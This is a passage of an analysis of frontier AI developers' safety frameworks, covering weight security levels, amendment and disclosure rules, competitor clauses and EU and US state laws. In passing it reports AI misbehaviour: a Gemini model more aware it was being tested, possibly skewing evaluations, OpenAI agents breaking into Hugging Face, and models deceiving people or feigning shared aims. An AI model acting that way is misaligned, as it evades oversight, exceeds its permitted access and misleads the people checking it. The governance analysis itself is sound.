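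Suppose Google and two rivals each have a model that has sped up AI research, and each protects it at SL2. The framework recommends SL3, but Google could judge SL2 adequate because its rivals do no better. If the rivals had the same rule, they could reason the same way, and all three could stay at SL2 indefinitely without breaking their policies.

The company has also weakened its language on pausing. In version 1.0, it said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security. In version 2.0, it said its response "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one, although they imply that a model with an unacceptable risk should go no further.

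Version 3.1 recommends a higher security standard but lets Google decide that an alternative is sufficient. The GovAI analysis overstates this by describing it as a commitment to the higher standard.

### Deployment safeguards as a case to be reviewed

For misuse, Google DeepMind builds and tests a set of safeguards rather than requiring a fixed list. It then makes a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before release, and the company may revise it afterward if monitoring turns up new information.

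| Version | What the company must prepare | What has to wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | At the second of three deployment levels above ordinary practice, a safety case with a target for robustness (no threshold had a level yet) | Deployment |
| 2.0 | A safety case for each misuse threshold reached | Release to the general public |
| 3.0 | The same, for misuse and AI research | Any release outside the company, and large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research |
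| 3.1 | A risk assessment, plus a safety case if the model has reached a critical level | Any release outside the company, and high-risk internal use of models that speed up AI research or might undermine control |

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind proposed safeguards aimed at keeping the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", with red-teamers confirming before release that they met the target. Dropping this target in version 2.0 was a loss, because outsiders could have compared the number with the results if the company had published it. The later versions require only that the governance body find the case adequate or the risk acceptable.

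They also let Google DeepMind argue that releasing a model adds little risk if another company has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. But the company decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the threshold because of the help it offers, yet need few safeguards because a rival's model offers the same help. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by measuring harm against the tools attackers had in 2023.

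Extending deployment safeguards to internal use addresses part of the problem that OpenAI discovered when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In version 3.1, high-risk internal use includes building security systems or automating AI research at any scale. But for the misuse thresholds, including cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside Google. An internal test of a model with dangerous hacking abilities would need them only if the model had also reached another threshold and Google considered the test a high-risk deployment.

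### The first Gemini models to reach a warning threshold

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that it has time to prepare. A model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, but not necessarily the security level recommended for the corresponding critical level.

In 2024, the company aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025, was the first model to reach the alert threshold for helping with severe cyberattacks. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without a safety report, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at an international summit. When the model came out, outsiders could not assess whatever safeguards Google had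 prepared in response to the alert.

Google DeepMind published more about the next case. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, that model had enough technical knowledge about some stages of making weapons to reach the alert threshold. The company had not established whether it had reached the critical level itself, and took additional precautions in the meantime:

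- Experts worked out which steps would be hardest for an attacker with few resources.
- Interventions in the model and the surrounding system blocked dangerous answers.
- A multi-tiered monitoring system looked for serious misuse, and the company could limit or disable abusive accounts.
- Red-teamers tested these protections, including with jailbreaks.

The published evidence on capabilities is fairly detailed. The company used multiple-choice tests from outside groups, open-ended questions marked by specialists, and expert red-teaming. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and some were more precise and potentially usable. In cybersecurity, it solved all 13 medium challenges in one set but only 3 of 13 hard ones. The company judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

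Google DeepMind relied on "an internal safety case" to argue that its protections addressed the risks it had found. The Deep Think card did not lay out that argument, so readers had to trust that it was sound. Anthropic's safeguards report, from the same summer, had at least let readers follow its argument and see where it was weak.

The company said its protections for the weights had "already been aligned with RAND SL2". It called SL2 the level "required" for the weapons threshold, although the framework only recommends it. This counts in the company's favour, because Deep Think had not been shown to need SL2. But the company named no outside assessor in its statement, and "aligned with" could mean that it had adopted SL2's aims rather than shown that its defences would stop the attackers SL2 describes.

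Google DeepMind described its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The company had studied past high-impact cyberattacks with specialists, estimated the cost of each step, and assessed how far AI could reduce that cost. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and that safeguards remained active.

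### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google at first limited the model to vetted defenders in the Fairwind Programme because of the model's cyber capabilities. It also reports that Google was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access. OpenAI had similarly restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions.

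Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive than the Deep Think card. It has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests, how well they resist jailbreaks, and outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also accused Google of choosing whichever earlier model made Argon look better in a given comparison. He found that Argon was much more aware than earlier models that it was being tested, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. If it did affect them, Google could place the model below a threshold it had reached.

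Mowshowitz also reports that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required ASL-3 in that situation. Google's framework has no equivalent rule for its security levels, because it recommends those levels for models that have reached a critical level. If a model may have reached one, the framework requires a response plan, whose contents Google decides case by case.

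The chapter on safety and security mitigations in Google's report has five parts, covering training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, control of the AI itself, and trusted access. None of them is about weight theft. Google DeepMind's claim for Deep Think would not show that Argon meets the recommended security level for misuse, because the claim concerned SL2 and the recommended level is now SL2+.

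### What the outside scale fixes, and who decides when it is met

RAND's scale does make changes easier to see. Anthropic could exclude engineers with access to the weights from the threats it protects against by redefining "sophisticated" in a footnote. If Google DeepMind wanted to stop protecting against insiders at SL3, it would have to recommend a lower level or openly depart from RAND's definition. The scale also lets outsiders compare developers, so anyone who knew RAND's levels could see in February 2025 that Google DeepMind was asking for less protection at its weapons threshold than Anthropic.

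SL2+ has less of this advantage because its meaning depends on a list that Google DeepMind wrote and can edit. The company also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks. This is consistent with the scale, since RAND meant the benchmarks only as guidance, but an auditor must then judge whether a particular set of controls would defeat a criminal syndicate.

Google DeepMind assesses its own security against the RAND levels, drawing on attempts to break into its own infrastructure. The framework does not assign this assessment to an auditor, and RAND does not certify companies. Version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response to an alert, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI analysis objects that the new governance section does not specify who can block a release or what happens when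 internal teams disagree.

The framework also gives no date by which Google must be able to meet SL3 or SL4. Google normally carries out its full capability assessment before a model's first release outside the company, when the weights already exist. Version 3.1 also allows it to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific protections. That may leave enough time to adjust a filter, but the measures Google DeepMind associates with SL4, such as isolating the weights and strengthening data centres, could take much longer.

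Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. If Google finds that a later model has significantly accelerated this research, the model will reach the next threshold, and the framework will recommend SL3 for weights that Google is already using.

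## Who may change a safeguard standard, and what must be disclosed

A developer whose safeguards fall short of its own standard can improve them, hold the model back or rewrite the standard. Rewriting is usually easiest, so it matters who has to agree and when outsiders find out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their own procedures for approving and disclosing changes. The European Union, California and New York have since added legal duties. GovAI says the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these duties, which may be why the laws let developers choose most of the safeguards.

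### The companies' amendment rules

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | Not specified | Any of seven named officers or groups |
| Who decides | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The legal department runs the process; board bodies oversee material changes |
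| When the public learns | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect | No rule | Within 30 days after a material change |
| Record of differences | Changelog | Changelog | No standing promise, though the 2025 text has a changelog | Changelog with reasons for material changes |

On paper, Anthropic has the strictest procedure. Its chief executive needs the board's approval to amend the policy, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can amend the Preparedness Framework alone, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic must also consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments but need not follow the Trust's advice. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but did not change its role in amendments.

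In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish any change before it took effect, but didn't say how long before. The company's update log entry on the insider change is dated 14 May 2025, the day the change took effect, so outsiders may have had a few hours' notice or none. Version 3.4 allows publication on the day a change takes effect. Outsiders lose little, because the old rule didn't give them time to object either.

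Anthropic decides how much its changelog reveals. A redline, which marks every altered word, is a better check because readers don't have to trust the company's summary. The changelog offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Anthropic rewrote so much in 2.0 and 3.0 that redlines would have been hard to read. A redline would have been useful for version 2.1, which made smaller changes, including dropping the promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

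The amendment rule also covers less than it used to. Version 2.2 contained the ASL-3 standard, so Anthropic could not change its wording without going to the board. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections at least as robust as its existing ones but adds that "specifics may change". It will describe changes in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve those reports, and the board and the Trust receive them afterwards.

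Suppose Anthropic stopped requiring a second person to approve access to the model weights and instead used automated monitoring that it considered equally good. It would not have to amend its policy, and if it made the change a week after publishing a risk report, outsiders might not learn of it for almost six months. Anthropic promises "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but it exempts temporary ones.

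OpenAI's procedure for the Preparedness Framework gives outsiders less to rely on. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year. It was still applying the April 2025 text to Astra in September 2026, but that does not break the promise, because a review need not lead to a revision.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards first and said it would revise the framework later. This was the right order when a model might already be dangerous. But it meant that the strictest requirements appeared in a blog post, and OpenAI has no stated procedure for withdrawing requirements announced that way. The role of its advisers has also become less clear. The 2025 framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to assess safeguards, but in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording in a post for general readers, or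 it could mean that some decisions no longer go to the group.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has a better amendment rule than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must publish its reasons for material changes and present the changes "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The text does not require either body to approve them.

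Google DeepMind is vaguer than the other two about who decides, which makes it harder to compare with them. It does not appear to have promised board approval for amendments or advance notice of them. It has published each version, so outsiders can at least compare the versions.

### Clauses about less careful competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous model without adequate protections. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its safeguards substantially only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

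By version 2.2, ordinary competition could be enough reason for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. In a footnote to the amendment rule, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

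Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That describes version 2.2 fairly, but it is a generous reading of the 2023 text, which was about emergencies.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set more conditions. It must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. A forecast is not enough, as it could have been for Anthropic. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area only if it:

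- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework would let OpenAI consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that the changes had split safety experts, though some praised the company for publishing the update at all. The clause is narrower than that description, since it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards but not to remove them. But the requirement that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's is weak when the rival has none, which is the case the clause was written for, because almost any safeguard would meet it. The main limit is therefore the first condition, and OpenAI itself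 decides whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, including what is publicly known about those deployments' protections. A rival's careless release could therefore help justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI through an ordinary decision, without triggering the duty to acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows the company to judge its security adequate by comparison with what others apply.

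Anthropic reversed the arrangement in version 3.0. Instead of promising strict safeguards and reserving the right to lower them, it made more modest promises and listed three situations in which it would do more. Version 3.4 has the same list:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
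| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model that could help design new biological weapons would not count unless it had also passed that threshold.

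Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic and a careless rival are level. Version 2.2 covered much the same situation in its footnote, but Anthropic would have had to amend that policy to lower a safeguard. Under version 3.4, it has made no promise to delay in that situation. It still has to maintain its ASL-3 protections, and it says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the list doesn't cover.

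Version 3.4 requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve Anthropic's risk report if the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models already impose the risk. The Trust can therefore stop Anthropic from relying on this argument, although it cannot block an amendment to the policy. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

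Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its clause. Anthropic did not mention competitors when it explained its May 2025 change. It cited competition to justify its 2026 rewrite, but said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. So it gave up the stricter promises before establishing that the conditions its old footnote set for lowering them had been met. OpenAI raised its requirements for Astra, and its clause obliges it to announce any reduction.

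### What the EU's Code of Practice fixes

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to provide adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to developers that don't sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed.

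The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. It also requires a "security goal", which is close to the attacker scope described in earlier sections. Each signatory writes its own goal, but the goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory should expect.

An appendix to the Code then lists security objectives and measures for achieving each, such as encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of people who could get access to them, and having outsiders review the security. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The Code therefore sets part of the security standard, the objectives and some default measures, but leaves the developer to decide how strong an attacker its defences must stop.

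OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the Code's structure. For insider threats, for example, it lists screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments for running models. But OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework under the Code, and the summary does not specify which attackers OpenAI's security must stop. The public cannot check whether the full version does.

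The Code is less specific about misuse. It requires safeguards to be appropriate and robust against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks. It gives examples of safeguards, including filters and staged access, but sets no minimum level of robustness. The developer defines what level of risk is acceptable and explains why.

The Code also has a version of a competitor clause, under which a signatory need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, since a thief could download the better model instead. But one company's decision to publish its weights can end other companies' duty under the Code to protect the weights of their less capable models.

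When a developer amends its framework, it must add a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and date. Within five business days of confirming the update, it must give unredacted access to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer doesn't need the office's permission or have to wait for a reply. The public may see less, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

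Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a weak safeguard as well as a missing document, but only after the developer has made its decision.

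### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework.

The developer must describe in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards and checks that they are adequate, and how it protects unreleased weights against theft by people inside or outside the company. But the law does not set a minimum for any of these. A developer could write that it protects its weights only against amateurs and would satisfy this part of the law as long as it did what it wrote.

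The law requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require anyone to accept the justification. OpenAI adopted the same 30-day limit for its Frontier Governance Framework, so the company can follow a weaker standard for up to 30 days before announcing it.

The duty to comply matters more because it turns a company's voluntary promise into one that California's attorney general can enforce, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each penalty is modest, at no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Still, a court case could produce evidence that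 the company would not otherwise release.

A developer can reduce its legal exposure by making its framework vaguer. If the developer promises that two people will approve every access to the weights, one unapproved access is a violation, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promises only "appropriate" controls.

The legal duty may not cover the better-known policies. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for them, not the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the document that serves as its framework under the law. If Anthropic weakened a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not necessarily have to publish a justification under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements could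 still apply if the company claimed to be doing something it wasn't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given the state grounds to challenge inadequate safeguards, though it would not have prescribed particular ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

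As amended, New York's law requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify material changes within 30 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York leaves the content of the safeguards to the developer.

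### The insider change under each set of rules

None of these laws was in force in May 2025, when Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against employees with access to the weights. Suppose that all of the laws had been in force, that the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under each, and that Anthropic had confirmed the change on 14 May, the day it took effect.

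| Rules | What Anthropic would have owed | Deadline (2025) | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | The new text and a changelog, made public | Before the change took effect on 14 May | Its board |
| EU Code of Practice | The full new text for the AI Office, with a changelog giving reasons | 21 May | Nobody in advance; the Commission could have demanded stronger protection afterwards |
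| California's SB 53 | The new text and a justification, made public, if the change was material | 13 June | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 13 June | Nobody |

The European deadline would have fallen one day before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the two American deadlines 22 days after the release. Anthropic published its text and reasons earlier than any of the laws would have required, so the laws would not have made this change more public. They would have had more effect on a company that did not publish its amendments promptly.

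California and New York would first have had to decide whether the change was material. Anthropic could have argued that it owed them nothing because it had described the change as minor. That argument should fail, since the change removed protection against the people best placed to steal the weights. If it did, the paragraph in Anthropic's changelog would probably have been a sufficient justification, because it gave a reason for each of the two capability thresholds. The weaknesses Greenblatt found in those reasons would not have mattered, because neither state's law requires a justification to be sound.

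The European Commission would have had firmer grounds for objecting. The Code requires the security goal to include insiders, and Anthropic could have replied that its goal still covered "basic" ones. But the Code's measures on insiders include background checks on people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access. These are largely the people Anthropic had put out of scope, and it would have had to screen them even if it kept its footnote. Screening is much weaker protection than having a second person inspect every command, however, so Anthropic could probably have satisfied the Code without restoring its old promise to mitigate most insider risk.

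The American laws would have been more useful in addressing Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic had broken its old rule before 14 May. In 2025, Anthropic's board was responsible for dealing with such a breach. Under SB 53, the breach could have violated state law, and the later amendment would not have excused it. The attorney general could have sought the facts that Anthropic left out of its update log, but to win, the state would still have had to show what "most insider risk" meant.

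## Arguments for and against fixing safeguards in advance

Under the new laws, developers have to follow the safeguards they write down, but they mostly choose what to write. They still have to decide how much to settle before they have a model that needs those safeguards. People disagree about how much to fix early and how hard it should be to change later, but nobody in the debate wants a text that can never change. When METR compared twelve developers' policies in December 2025, all twelve provided for updates, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

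Karnofsky has argued on both sides. He made the public case for if-then commitments in 2024, and later led the rewrite in which Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest standards unilaterally. He is married to Anthropic's president, and disclosed in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that this gave him a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. This interest is a reason to check his arguments against the record, but they still deserve attention because few other people have tried to run a company under such a policy.

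### What a developer cannot know yet

In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and protections then in development could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Three months later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. If he is right, a detailed list of safeguards for a future model will include many that later seem misguided.

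He partly answered this in the Carnegie paper, arguing that a developer does not need perfect foresight because many different threats call for the same protections. Strong security for model weights, for example, would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic's plans support his point about security, since much of its 2023 list, including approval by more than one person, was still in them a year later.

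Protection against misuse has been harder to predict. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because Anthropic's policy put pressure on them to make models resistant to jailbreaks. They still had to develop the measure that would meet this fixed goal, so a list of the measures known in 2023 would have been a poor substitute for it.

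The threat may also turn out differently than expected. Anthropic made this argument about hacking in version 2.2 of its policy, in a passage that METR reproduces. It declined to specify safeguards in advance, partly because it might later learn that strict ones were unnecessary, for example if the same abilities helped defenders. But because it waited, the company had no written standard for access when it had to restrict its Mythos models. Uncertainty about a threat is a good reason to label a safeguard provisional, but a weaker reason not to write one.

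Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic was still in it more than nine months after activating ASL-3. He concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that would be both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. He thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded and encourage its rivals.

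This is a serious objection to requiring very expensive safeguards as soon as a developer becomes unsure whether a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to requiring cheaper ones. Anthropic has kept its classifiers running for as long as it has been unsure. A developer could also plan for this uncertainty by writing two standards, one for a model that it cannot show to be safe and a stricter one for a model that it has found to be dangerous.

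### Effort spent on the wrong controls

Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of "business pain". He sees three dangers in asking for too much: staff who care about safety spend their time on compliance instead of better work, people who find a rule unreasonable satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and others in the company come to resent safety work in general.

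Karnofsky's main example is ASL-3 security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. He is no longer sure that protecting the weights was the best security goal to put first.

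The example does not show that a fixed list was to blame. Anthropic had replaced its 2023 list with broader criteria in October 2024, and Karnofsky writes that the company focused on measures it judged important or promising. A company that chooses its controls freely can also misjudge its priorities. If the mistake was to prioritize the weights, the problem was the goal, which version 2.0 had kept.

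Karnofsky also describes a confusion that a more definite standard might have prevented. Some people at Anthropic believed that ASL-3 security had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that such employees were out of scope, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data. If Anthropic had settled early which attackers the standard covered, staff would have known which target they were working towards, and they would have had the argument about insiders earlier than the week before a release.

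### How long strong security takes

Safeguards that take years to build are the best ones to decide on early. In the 2024 Carnegie paper, Karnofsky explained that a commitment helps a company plan, because if it expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years, it can work backwards and hire enough people to have the protections ready. He cited Anthropic's statement that its security and red-teaming teams, among others, had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

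By 2026 Karnofsky was much less hopeful about the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection so quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he reports that work towards ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and the company seemed to have a choice between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvement.

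He concludes that a good target is ambitious but achievable, and compares it to running, where someone trying to beat their own five-kilometre record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record. This is convincing as advice on motivating a department, but a runner's choice of target doesn't endanger anyone else. The security a model needs depends on who wants to steal it, so if the achievable target is too low, the developer may meet it and still have the weights stolen.

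The experience with ASL-4 is also poor evidence against writing a standard early, because Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard. Its engineers had the general aim of stopping attacks by states, but no dated list of intermediate steps. The Roadmap that replaced the levels has such steps, and Anthropic could have published a similar one in 2023 alongside the stricter aim. This might not have produced security against states by 2027, but it would have shown much sooner how far away that security was.

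An outsider who commented on Karnofsky's post recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that the company could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would change the standard before it had to meet it. He says most of them dismissed this and said Anthropic would pause if necessary. Anthropic did change the standard, but his prediction also gives a reason against fixing safeguards in advance. If a sceptic could see early on that the goal was out of reach, keeping it in writing for longer would not have made the model weights safer.

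### A standard written by the company that has to meet it

A developer that specifies safeguards only when a model is nearly ready knows which ones it can have in place by the release date, so it has a strong reason to decide that those are sufficient. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because people under pressure tend to find arguments for what they already have.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic chose its Roadmap goals by asking who would have to be involved in each one and whether those people thought it was doable. It had based its old standards on what would make the risk low, which he thinks distorted its priorities. The new method is a sensible way to draw up a work plan, but a company that sets its goals this way will rarely promise something it cannot deliver, however dangerous its models become. Anthropic does still publish its view of what would keep the risk low,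 as recommendations for the industry, so readers can at least measure the gap between those and its own goals.

There is also pressure in the other direction. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track, though he does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a demanding safeguard fixed in advance can make the test that is supposed to trigger it less reliable. To address this without weakening the safeguard, someone with no stake in the release could decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

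GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about the 2026 rewrite but came to accept it. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest than to keep commitments nobody will follow. Their argument for dropping the promise to pause is persuasive, but it does not settle what to do about safeguards that would be burdensome but feasible for a company. The reviewers also thought Anthropic could have bound itself to more.

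Critics replied that a promise means little if whoever made it can withdraw it. One commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to change only the details. He also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, since the rewrite took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025.

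That year is good evidence that large changes are slow, but small ones are not. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Two appeared while Karnofsky was working on the rewrite, including the one with the insider footnote, and four appeared in the months after it. An amendment of a few words can remove a lot of protection, so its length is a poor guide to how much resistance it should meet.

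The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the argument for early standards further than the other sources here. It proposes that developers adopt whatever protections they would have promised several years ago. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have said that development should stop if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have now done such things or come close, so companies should pause. The idea is a useful check on standards that weaken a little each year, but a rule based on it has two faults. Anyone can imagine the 2020 promise that suits them, and the post admits that nobody knows which protections would be appropriate, so it gives no way to end the pause.

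Outsiders also need a standard they can check, though a precise standard can still be lenient. According to METR, xAI's policy allows a model to be released if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone who runs the test can see whether a model passes, but a model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass. Karnofsky responds to complaints about vague policies by arguing that outsiders should compare what companies publish about their risks and goals. This works as long as the publications are candid, and GovAI's reviewers point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

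### Fixing the attacker and leaving the measures open

Several designs are meant to keep the benefits of an early standard without a long list of controls. The simplest is to specify which attackers the developer must stop and let the developer choose how. Google DeepMind does roughly this with its RAND levels, and says it expects the concrete measures at each level to "evolve substantially". Anthropic rejected lists of controls for future levels, but still wants developers to say which actors their arguments address.

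Specifying in advance which attackers the safeguards must stop, while leaving the methods open, suits what people can foresee. Criminal gangs, disgruntled engineers and foreign intelligence services will all still exist in five years, but the methods that stop them will have changed. This approach would also have settled the confusion over ASL-3 security if the text had defined "insider" clearly.

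A promise to protect against specified attackers is hard for outsiders to check, like any promise about outcomes, and it becomes harder to keep as attackers' tools improve. A developer that foresees this growing difficulty may promise from the start to protect only against weaker attackers.

### A minimum floor

A floor is a set of measures that a developer may add to but not drop. Anthropic has set one by promising to keep its protections at least as robust as those of ASL-3, although it reserves the right to change the specifics. Karnofsky thinks lists of measures make most sense where people understand the protections well, and that this is at least moderately true of ASL-3, which already exists.

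GovAI's reviewers suggest another kind of minimum, a set level of staffing or investment for each safety goal. Money and staff are easy to count, and a company can promise them without knowing which research will succeed. But they are a poor measure of safety, since a company can spend a lot on a project that fails.

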